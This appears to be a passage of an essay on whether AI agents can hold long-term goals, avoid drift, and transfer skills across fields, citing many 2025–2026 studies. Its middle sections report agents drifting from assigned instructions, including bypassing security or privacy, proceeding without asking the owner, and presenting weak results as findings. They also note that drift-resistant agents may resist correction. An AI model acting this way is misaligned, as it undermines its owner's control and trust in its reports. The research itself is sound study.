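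People also underestimate how long their own work will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross reported in 1994 that students finishing a thesis expected to need 34 days on average, or 49 if everything went as badly as possible, but took 56. Attention fades over much shorter periods. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of these in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

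Large projects also often miss their targets. Bent Flyvbjerg has collected data on more than 16,000 of them. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report that about 48% stayed within budget, 8.5% met both budget and schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. Average cost overruns ranged from 1% for solar power to 238% for nuclear waste storage, with the Olympic Games second worst at 157%.

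Poor reasoning explains only some of these failures. Flyvbjerg argues that promoters often understate costs on purpose, because an honest estimate might lose them the contract. They would have the same incentive to get low estimates from an AI. For planners who are honestly too optimistic, he recommends looking up how long similar projects took and starting from there, which a person can do with a spreadsheet.

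### A mind without boredom

Sotala argues that a mind that never grew bored or tired of its work would have a clear advantage over people. He takes two methods for achieving this from the researcher Carl Shulman, both of which apply to uploads, human minds transferred to a computer. An operator could copy an upload while it was rested and motivated, delete it when it tired, and start again from the copy. Or the operator could edit out the effects of fatigue directly. An AI system designed from scratch might never need boredom.

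Something like the first method already works. Language models do not tire, but Sinha and colleagues found that they make more errors once their own mistakes fill the context window. Meyerson and colleagues gave each move of a million-move puzzle to a fresh instance, in effect using a rested copy each time.

Sotala also warns that a mind that can change its own motivation could damage that motivation. An upload distressed by the death of friends might give itself the delusion that they are alive, and then no longer want to fix it. This is an example of wireheading, where a mind alters itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it is not. Even without wireheading, a change in motivation could leave the mind worse at pursuing its original goals. Sotala suggests that the mind could try to prove beforehand that a change is harmless, or test it on copies of itself.

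Some human lapses are also useful. Boredom pushes people to leave an activity that is no longer worth the effort. The ecologist Eric Charnov showed in 1976 that an animal feeding on scattered patches does best to leave a patch when its rate of finding food there drops to the average for the whole area. An animal that never lost interest would keep searching a nearly empty patch when there was more food nearby. Some impatience makes sense too, because promised rewards may never arrive. If a promise has a 5% chance of falling through each year, $100 in ten years is worth only about $60 on average, even to someone with perfect patience.

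Without boredom, an agent can persist at something that isn't working. In Vending-Bench, some agents in 2025 got stuck in loops and rarely recovered. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents had to build 3D browser games from a written description and an empty folder. For every model tested, the builds that ended in a playable game used 20% to 30% fewer tool calls than those that stalled. Harder games may explain part of the difference, but much of the agents' effort clearly went into builds that stalled.

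A machine could quit at the right time without boredom by following an explicit rule, such as stopping when a project would cost more to finish than it would then be worth. Suppose the furniture maker has spent 3 million on the factory and needs another 5 million to finish it, but demand has fallen and the finished factory will be worth only 4 million. The manager should stop, since the 3 million is gone either way. People find this hard when they have staked their reputation on a project. A machine could do better if its estimates of the remaining cost and the final value are sound.

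### How training could produce distant goals

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task and receives a score, and training adjusts its weights to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on the final result, training can favour actions that help much later. AlphaZero learned chess this way, with no reward for capturing pieces, so it could learn to give up its queen when that helped it win.

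Barak and Edelman object that this learning signal may shrink exponentially as tasks get longer. If each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, few attempts at a long task earn a reward, and an agent cannot learn much from attempts that all score zero. With a 5% chance of a dead end at each of 100 steps, 0.6% of attempts succeed, so the agent needs 169 attempts on average for a single success. At 200 steps, it needs about 28,500.

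AlphaZero avoided this difficulty partly because chess allows few moves in any position. A chess program can also return to an earlier position and try another move, whereas nobody can rerun a factory project from month eight.

Barak and Edelman conclude that developers will build powerful systems by training them on short tasks, and that such systems need not acquire long-term goals. They give the example of a language model trained to predict one word at a time. If the model wrote "blah" over and over, its total score over a long text might rise, because each further "blah" would soon be very easy to predict. But training scored each prediction separately, on text that people had written, so it did not reward the model for making a few worse predictions now to get a better total later.

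The three main replies are all objections to the assumption that the agent faces a long task with a fixed chance of ruin at every step. The table shows how much that chance matters.

| Chance of a dead end per step | Attempts surviving 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically none |
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.05% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

Developers can reward intermediate results. If they divide a 100-step task into ten equal stretches and let the agent restart from the end of the last stretch it completed, an agent with a 5% chance of failure at each step needs about 17 short attempts to finish the task. But the agent may learn to collect the intermediate rewards for their own sake, just as a manager who earned a bonus for every permit might apply for permits the company did not need.

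Training can also start with short tasks and move on to longer ones. Even with a 5% chance of a dead end at each step, 60% of ten-step attempts avoid one, which gives the agent plenty to learn from. If this practice cuts the chance to 0.5% per step, 61% of 100-step attempts will avoid a dead end, and training can continue at that length.

The third reply is that skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. An agent that has learned to notice and correct mistakes can do so at step 900 as well as at step 9, so many mistakes that would otherwise end the task no longer do.

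Results from 2025 support these replies, at least in mathematics. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by rewarding little besides correct final answers. The model's score on a well-known mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%. Its solutions grew to thousands of words, and it began to reconsider earlier steps, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. The reward signal persisted because the model had already learned enough from a vast amount of text to solve some of the problems before this training began.

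Motwani and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, trained a model on chains of short school maths problems in which each answer fed into the next. They rewarded only the last answer and made the chains longer as training went on. The model also improved on harder competition problems, in the best case roughly doubling its accuracy.

These successes come from a field with checkable answers and unlimited attempts, where Barak and Edelman would expect reinforcement learning to work. Skill at short tasks also transfers to long ones less reliably than these results suggest. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to imitate single steps of a program that searches for the lowest point of a function. They then had each network take many steps, each starting from where its last one ended. The results grew less consistent with every step. As the networks got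 larger, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at staying on course.

The objection is therefore too pessimistic about tasks that take hours or days on a computer, as the growth in METR's time horizons also suggests. It remains strong for projects that take years, allow only one attempt and have no agreed score. To overcome it there through reliability alone, an agent would have to avoid ruin at 1,999 steps out of 2,000, as the table's bottom row shows.

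### Do agents keep to their goals?

An agent does not have to acquire a distant goal in training, because its owner can write one down. The agent may still depart from that goal gradually, which researchers call goal drift. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, distinguishes drift from a loss of accuracy, since an agent can perform every step competently while working towards the wrong goal. One cause of drift is the compression of earlier text when the context window fills up, which can silently remove material the agent still needs.

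Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a stock-trading simulation to measure drift. They made a language model the portfolio manager of a fictional firm and told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 trading quarters, it received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal but contained no order to switch. The drift score is how far the share of the budget going to suitable stocks falls below its level in a run without pressure. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

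All four models, which date from 2024, drifted. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Telling the models to pursue only that goal and ignore the other nearly eliminated the drift.

A second experiment tested whether a subgoal can displace the main goal. The agent first had to make money so that it could cut emissions later, and then recognise when to switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still switched back after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, and in 240 runs it never bought the wrong stocks after the switch. Its only lapse was sometimes failing to sell a few old ones, a weakness that was greater in the other models. A manager at the furniture maker with the same weakness would stop signing contracts for a cancelled product but never close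 the warehouse that stores it.

To find the cause of drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler text of the same length, and the drift mostly disappeared. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, it returned. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour. The explanation is tentative because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

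Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted under pressure. But when they took over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued to drift. In the hardest version, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right goal within ten quarters. Many of the others recognised the goal and invested new money correctly, but kept the old stocks. Although the set-up is artificial, this weakness matters because long projects usually involve handovers.

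Drift also depends on what the owner asks for. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents an instruction and then twelve programming requests, with comments in the code that argued against the instruction. In one experiment, the instruction told GPT-5 mini to make a payment service faster by skipping a security check. The model complied at first, but by the ninth request it was violating the instruction in every run. When the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed, the model hardly drifted. The study covers only three small models, with ten runs per experiment, and the pattern varied between models; Grok Code Fast 1 gave up privacy under pressure.

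GPT-5 mini may not have done anything wrong. According to some of the comments in these experiments, auditors or lawyers had forbidden what the instruction required. An employee ought to take such a comment seriously, so what counts as drift here might elsewhere count as revising a goal in light of evidence. But a good employee would stop and ask the owner, and the agents often went ahead without asking. Anyone able to edit the code could exploit this by inventing a security problem.

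The most recent and longest test is the most favourable to premise 4. The game-building agents of Bai and colleagues typically worked for several hours and made around a thousand calls to the model, while software compressed their context several times. The researchers sampled actions from each quarter of a run and had a language model judge whether they still served the task. It judged that between 96% and 100% of them did, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% throughout. In most of the few violations, the agents broke instructions about how to work, for example by starting to write code when told only to plan.

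Nobody in that study tried to lead the agents astray, and a language model did the grading. The score measures only whether an agent was working on the right thing. Even the best configuration met less than two thirds of the functional requirements, so holding to the goal was far from enough to complete the work. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that drift can build up from actions that each look plausible, and that a check at the end may find it only after much of the work is done.

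These experiments give some support to MIRI's claim that finishing long tasks and holding to a goal go together, since newer models have improved at both. But an agent can hold to the main goal and forget the conditions attached to it. For example, a manager might open a factory on time but forget that the owner had ruled out night shifts.

### Coherent and incoherent errors

An agent that misses its goal may be pursuing a different one consistently, or it may be making errors that serve no goal at all. Hägele and colleagues set out to tell these apart. They ran the same model on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

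error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has only bias. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 to 1.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This is partly because harder questions take longer. But when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, the long ones were still more incoherent, though about as accurate.

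Longer reasoning may not cause incoherence, because incoherence may itself lead a model to reason longer. Telling models to think longer made them slightly more coherent in every case except Sonnet 4. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Incoherence is easy to misread because it is a ratio of variance to total error. Suppose one model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a better model has 0.05 of each. The better model has a quarter of the total error and varies less, yet its incoherence is 50%, compared with 25% for the other. High incoherence also doesn't show that a model has lost its goal. A manager whose only goal is to open the factory, but who makes a different mistake on each attempt, would score high.

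The result does count against the idea that advanced AI would flawlessly pursue a fixed aim. It also suggests averaging the answers from several attempts as a remedy. This reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, so 32 attempts left about 3% of it. Averaging works for exam questions, but Hägele and colleagues point out that actions in the world often cannot be undone. The furniture maker, for example, cannot repeatedly open a factory and average the results.

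People may be no more coherent than AI models. Hägele and colleagues report a survey in which one group ranked people, animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and separate groups ranked them by coherence. Those that seemed more intelligent tended to seem less coherent. These rankings are impressions rather than measurements, but they fit the everyday observation that clever people often have many aims and change them.

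### Changing course

Agents revise their plans when someone else gives them a reason to. In the largest game-building tasks, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's actions that followed its original plan fell from 100% to 91% by the last quarter, though all its actions still served the goal. Most of the departures were sensible responses to additions approved after the agent had written the plan.

Some models had more trouble switching to a new goal. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the original instruction to favour emissions without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on with the old goal, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. An owner would not normally change an instruction without saying so, but the result shows that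 an agent can appear to be holding to a goal when it is only continuing its past behaviour. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift very strongly may also resist correction by people.

Recognising without help that an approach has failed is harder still. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using research questions from two unpublished papers. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question and write a publishable paper. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers graded the agent's papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

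The two agents did all the engineering without human help and suggested research directions much like the original authors', so they could derive subgoals from a broad question. But they then tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. They had instructions to get reviews from other AI systems, and none of the reviews they got over dozens of rounds recommended acceptance. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats.

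The agents also misjudged time, but in the opposite way from the students writing theses. Although they do not get bored, they rushed through the early exploration and stopped too soon, with hours left and less than half of the $3,000 spent, when their papers did not meet their own standards.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI system's work. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, had also argued publicly that AI will progress less dramatically than many expect. But a second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, reproduced nearly all the failures, and the agents' own reviewers had raised many of the same complaints as the human graders.

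### Choosing what to work on

The agents in the research trials received their questions, so the trials did not test whether an agent can find a question worth asking. Evidence on that ability is limited, and most of it comes from AI companies describing their own work.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and humans supervise the work. The figure suggests a rapid shift in who carries out research, but it does not show who decided that the work was worth doing, because it is possible to lead a project that someone else chose.

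OpenAI was more explicit in the same month. When it announced that it had reached its target of an automated research intern, a system that performs well-defined research tasks under human direction, it added that "people still set our research priorities". This is also the company's own account. In one scenario that Anthropic described in June, AI lets 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more while humans keep control of the direction. The Decoder reports that Anthropic believes it is on course for this scenario. None of this proves that AI systems could not set priorities, since companies may keep that job for people out of caution.

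This ability may improve more slowly than the others because feedback on it is slow and incomplete. Developers can tell within minutes whether a program works, but it may take years to learn whether a research question was worth asking, and nobody learns what the rejected questions would have led to. Barak and Edelman's objection is therefore strongest here. Developers can get quick feedback by training a model to imitate the judgement of experienced researchers, but that rewards agreement with people and gives no direct reason to expect the model to surpass them.

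Some choices also have no correct answer. An AI system might predict better than any manager how much the furniture maker would earn from a factory abroad, but it could not tell from prediction alone whether the owner should want the extra profit or a smaller firm that the family can run without hiring a manager.

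## Reasoning across fields and transferring skills

Premise 5 is that a general AI is skilled in many fields, and that what it learns in one helps it in others. This second ability, called transfer, is easy to confuse with breadth, which is knowing many fields, and with combination, which is joining ideas from several fields to solve one problem.

Suppose the furniture maker's manager has breadth, knowing both tax law and soil engineering. The manager combines the two fields by noticing that a site with poor soil qualifies for a tax credit worth more than the cost of the deeper foundations it needs. Neither breadth nor combination requires transfer, because studying tax law may not have made the manager any better at engineering.

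Breadth, transfer and combining ideas across fields also need different evidence. An exam in forty subjects measures breadth. Measuring transfer requires training a model in one field and testing it in another. Combination is the hardest to establish, because a model that seems to have joined two ideas may be reproducing a link someone else made earlier.

### Why people specialise

The argument that AI would have an advantage in breadth starts from the limit on how much one person can learn. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, argues that each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything new. People are born knowing almost nothing and learn at a limited rate. Inventors can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or learn a narrower field and rely on colleagues for the rest.

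Jones tested this on 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999 and the birth dates of about 55,000 inventors. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and team size grew in all 36 technological fields he examined. Inventors' age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields between patents, which Jones interprets as a 6% rise in specialisation per decade.

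Cheaper travel and communication could also explain larger teams, but they explain less well why, at any one time, patents that build on more earlier patents have larger teams and more specialised inventors. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average, compared with 1.41 for amusement device patents. The age at first patent was about 29 in nearly every field, so people seem to cope with a deeper field mainly by learning a smaller part of it.

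A language model avoids much of this burden. Its training covers more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and the developer pays for that training once. But this advantage is limited to what people have written down. The training data probably doesn't include, for example, how a local permit office treats an incomplete form.

Breadth is also mainly an advantage over individuals, since companies can get it by hiring. But the right person can be hard to find. Jones cites the invention of the microprocessor, where the two engineers who designed the architecture did not know how to turn it into a working chip, and perhaps only one person in the world, Federico Faggin, did. A single mind with the knowledge of all three would not have needed to find him.

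People who use AI gain breadth too. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), an OpenAI study, classified over 800,000 work messages from American ChatGPT users in eight groups of occupations. Excluding generic tasks such as writing emails, 43.5% of the messages concerned work that traditionally belongs to another occupation. The study did not measure how well people did this work.

### Fish oil and cold fingers

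The standard example of combination comes from a human. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, was reading about Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers close. He put together two sets of findings:

1. Research on Raynaud's syndrome linked it to thick blood, platelets that clump easily, and blood vessels that constrict too readily.
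2. Research on fish oil had found that it reduces all three.

It followed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, an idea nobody had proposed. There were about 2,000 articles on the syndrome and 1,000 on fish oil, but the two groups of researchers had little reason to read each other's work. In a letter published in 1989, Swanson reported that a controlled trial with 32 patients had supported the idea. The trial was small, and its report said only that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure".

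Swanson was not a physician, and his argument takes no deep skill in either subject. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that a system with most of recorded human thought would find many connections of this kind. Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues (2013), in *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications*, used software to recover Swanson's connection semi-automatically from the medical literature, although they knew what they were looking for.

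Without that knowledge, choosing among connections becomes harder than seeing them. A list of 20,000 medical topics contains about 200 million pairs. Suppose one pair in 100,000 points to a real treatment, for a total of 2,000. A method that recognises all of these but also wrongly accepts 1% of the other pairs would produce two million false leads, or 1,000 for each real treatment, and somebody would have to run trials to tell them apart. A machine that has read everything therefore needs very good judgement about which connections are plausible before its breadth leads to many discoveries.

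### How one subject could help with another

A language model uses the same weights for every subject. To predict the next line of a proof, a program or a contract, it has to keep track of what each name refers to. If training on programs improves this ability, it may change weights that the model also uses for contracts. Because the number of weights is limited, training may favour one procedure that works in many fields over a separate procedure for each.

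Sharing weights can also do harm, because a change that improves performance in one field may worsen it in another. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found both effects. They trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, further on mathematics problems in two ways. One version learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. The other, trained with reinforcement learning, wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

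| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, programming, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but their four scores average 51.0.)

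Imitation and reinforcement learning both improved the model's mathematics, but imitation badly damaged its skills that need little reasoning. Huan and colleagues found the same contrast among more than 20 models trained by other developers. This is probably because imitation trains a model to match someone else's wording at every step, while reinforcement learning strengthens solutions the model already produces. Reinforcement learning also changed the model's measured internal activity less than imitation did, which fits this explanation.

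The gain in other reasoning is less general than it looks from the average, because the planning test raises that average. Scores on that test rose from 10.7 to 65.4 with reinforcement learning and to 68.6 with imitation. Without it, the average rises from 36.6 to 46.2 with reinforcement learning but only to 37.5 with imitation. The planning gain is so large that part of it may also come from learning the answer format the test requires.

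Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, October 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. The Gemma model had already learned to follow instructions and the Qwen model had not, so Qwen may simply have had more room to improve.

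Cheng and colleagues compared the methods the Qwen model used on 240 questions before and after the training. After the training, it used fewer different methods per question, an average of 2.66 instead of 3.24. But in 12.7% of its answers, it used a method that had not appeared in any of its 16 attempts at that question before the training. On one programming problem, the model compared every pair of positions in all 16 earlier attempts, but used a much faster search in 11 of the 16 later ones.

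Their explanation is that training changes which methods a model prefers, and that this preference carries over to other fields whether or not it suits them. Suppose a model facing a new kind of problem would choose method A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and mathematics training then removes C. In their simplified theory, A and B keep their relative shares, so A rises to 62.5%. The training helps if A is the method that works, but if only C works, the success rate drops from 20% to zero.

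Some skills carry over more easily than others. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that training the same small Qwen model with reinforcement learning in any of four fields raised its mathematics score by about 20 points, but its logic and puzzle scores barely changed unless it trained on logic or puzzles.

The model got better at mathematics no matter what it practised, which suggests that it already had much of the skill and that training mainly brought it out. Working methods can also transfer between fields. In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025), a model learned to run small programs while solving mathematics problems, and then also did better in physics, biology, business and philosophy.

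Developers have long believed that training on computer code improves general reasoning. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens, with and without pure code, replacing the code with more of the other training data. Including the code improved programming but lowered mathematics results by about 14%. The researchers attribute earlier reports of a benefit to texts that mix code with explanation, which they kept in both versions. Because the total amount of text was fixed, the experiment shows that code was less useful for mathematics than the text it replaced, but it doesn't show that code itself does harm.

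AI systems do transfer skills between fields, but unevenly, and nobody can yet reliably predict from the subject of the training where transfer will occur. Transfer in humans is no better established. Since Thorndike and Woodworth's 1901 experiments, psychologists have repeatedly found that practice at one skill does little for skills that do not resemble it.

### What test scores have in common

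Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.79 between tests of the same kind and 0.68 between tests of different kinds. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed a similar pattern in people and proposed that a single "general intelligence" explained it.

Researchers measure the pattern by looking for the one weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation as possible. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, its share is

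(1 + (K − 1)·r) / K

so five tests that correlate at 0.875 give 90%. In people the share is typically 40% to 60%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 models on five tests, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten.

These figures show that few models are excellent at one subject and bad at the rest, but they are poor evidence that skills transfer between subjects. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Similarly, a model from 2025 beats one from 2022 at almost everything, so scores would correlate even if every skill had needed separate work. Epoch AI warns that tests covering a wide range of years show higher correlations for this reason.

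Comparing models of similar age reduces the problem but leaves few models to compare. Krakauer found that the share fell from 92% among models released in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The later group contained only four models, which he says is too few to confirm a change.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce the same correlations between benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Epoch AI also found a second, weaker pattern in which Anthropic's Claude models were relatively good at agentic tasks and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics.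 That matches what Anthropic chose to work on, which is slight evidence for the contingent world.

A general AI could be capable in many fields in either world. In the contingent world, though, each new field would take about as much effort to learn as the last, and the second half of premise 5 would be mostly false.

### Games without instructions

François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, objects to judging intelligence by skill because developers can train a system to be skilled at any task with enough data. He instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On this view, a model could pass every exam and still not be very intelligent.

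ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a test built around this idea. It consists of small games on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning, and how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so knowing many fields is of little use. The designers also check that no single short program could solve two of the games.

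*Schema* (2026) explains that the score gives more weight to later levels and penalizes players who take more actions than humans. The penalty is quadratic, so a player who takes twice as many actions as a human earns about a quarter of the credit.

In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra achieved two very different scores on games that ARC Prize had not published:

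| Set-up | What the model keeps between turns | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Only the notes it chooses to write | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, compressed when it grows long | 99.9% |

The Standard set-up is the right one for comparing models because it is the same for every company. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that a widely shared comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed scores from the Standard and Provider Adapter set-ups. Much of the difference between the set-ups comes from memory. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a large gain for Sol from the same kind of change.

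The higher score seems fairer for comparison with people, because people also remember what they were thinking a move ago. In that set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The median covers only members of the public who completed the level, so it doesn't represent experts or people who gave up. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure.

The score counts actions, but not the money spent on a run or the enormous amount of training before the test. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they completed.

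That training is also the main reason the result is hard to interpret. Astra brought useful general habits to the games, such as tracking objects and writing down rules in a compact notation, which looks like transfer. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games it practised on. ARC Prize suspects that models had practised on tasks like those in its earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' colour code in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it.

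Even so, the result counts against ARC Prize's claim in March that models can reason well only in fields where they have plenty of knowledge, but only for small worlds with fixed rules and a definite way to win. ARC Prize stresses this limit and does not claim that Astra is a general AI.

### Mathematics and a disputed enzyme

Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, contains research-level problems. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of a corrected version of the set. OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark and has had access to many of the problems, but Epoch AI withheld some. The reported score means Astra missed at most one problem, so it must have solved nearly all of the withheld ones too.

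This is strong evidence of breadth within mathematics. Many of the problems require methods from several branches, so it is also some evidence of an ability to combine them. But the person who wrote each problem already knew that an answer existed and that those methods could be combined to reach it.

AI systems don't have that help with open problems. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom replied that the model had found published solutions he had not known about. This was a useful demonstration of broad knowledge, but the model had not discovered the solutions itself. In January 2026 AI systems produced a proof for problem 728 on Bloom's site with little human help. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, called this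 a milestone, but noted that similar results by similar methods already existed.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. For those, people still need to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. OpenAI warns that results without such a proof may contain errors, so they remain unconfirmed until specialists have read them. The checked proofs show that a model can produce a large amount of new mathematics. Mathematicians will need much longer to judge how far each one connects distant ideas and how far it extends a familiar method.

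Outside mathematics, credit is harder to assign. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If those findings already contained the decisive link, Claude did not make the connection. Settling such a case would require a record of what the model had received and when. Swanson's case is clearer because he worked from published articles that anyone can search.

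In all of these cases people had also chosen the problem or the area to work on.

### Is any intelligence general?

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is highly specialised. He calculated that a brain could learn only a tiny fraction of the ways to sort all possible images into two groups. If the optic nerve has a million fibres, each on or off, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such ways, but a brain with 10^14 connections, at 32 bits each, can be in at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) states.

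Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but that brains and AI models could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. People evolved as hunter-gatherers but still invented chess and modern science. LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary.

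It does seem to be. LeCun's calculation is right, but nearly all the groupings it counts are arbitrary sortings of visual noise that nobody would want to learn. Hassabis's argument from principle also proves little, since an ordinary laptop could compute anything computable with enough time and memory. Premise 5 requires only a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work people do. If people are as specialised as LeCun thinks, that standard is easier to reach, and a system has more room to exceed it.

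Both men drew on the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in the 1990s. Averaged over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well on cases it has not seen. Suppose a learner knows the answers to nine yes-or-no questions and has to predict the tenth. If every list of ten answers is equally likely, the tenth is "yes" half the time whatever the other nine were, so no method can predict it better than chance.

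The real world is far more regular than that average. Objects persist, causes have similar effects on different days, and simple patterns are common, which is why people can learn at all. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence reflects this by giving simpler environments more weight. The theorems do imply that a learner succeeds only where its assumptions fit, so a model trained on human text could do badly in environments with different patterns. But they leave open the possibility that a machine could be better than people at the problems people have.

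### Uneven skill and physical work

A more practical objection is that current models' abilities are uneven. OpenAI's agents, for example, did far better at monitoring training runs than at writing code to run finished models, though the two tasks look closely related. ARC Prize explains this unevenness by arguing that today's models can automate a field when they have enough knowledge of it and their answers can be checked exactly. Developers can keep adding such fields, so the gaps may shrink even if models get no better at transferring skills between fields.

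Gaps in an AI system's skills most hurt its ability to combine them, because one weak skill can spoil a project that depends on ten. A system that handled nine of them perfectly but got the tenth right 25% of the time would get the whole project right only 25% of the time. People have gaps too, but an experienced manager usually knows where they are and calls in a specialist.

Physical work remains one of the largest gaps. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in which simulated robots do 50 household tasks, the winning entry scored 26%, even with credit for partly finished tasks. That result is a year old and the field moves fast, but the successes of 2026 give little evidence of progress on physical work, because FrontierMath is purely abstract and ARC-AGI-3 is turn-based so that reflexes and perception matter less.

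Training choices may affect even a model's understanding of the physical world. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), small models trained on a larger share of code did worse on questions of physical common sense, though the study compared only three shares of code.

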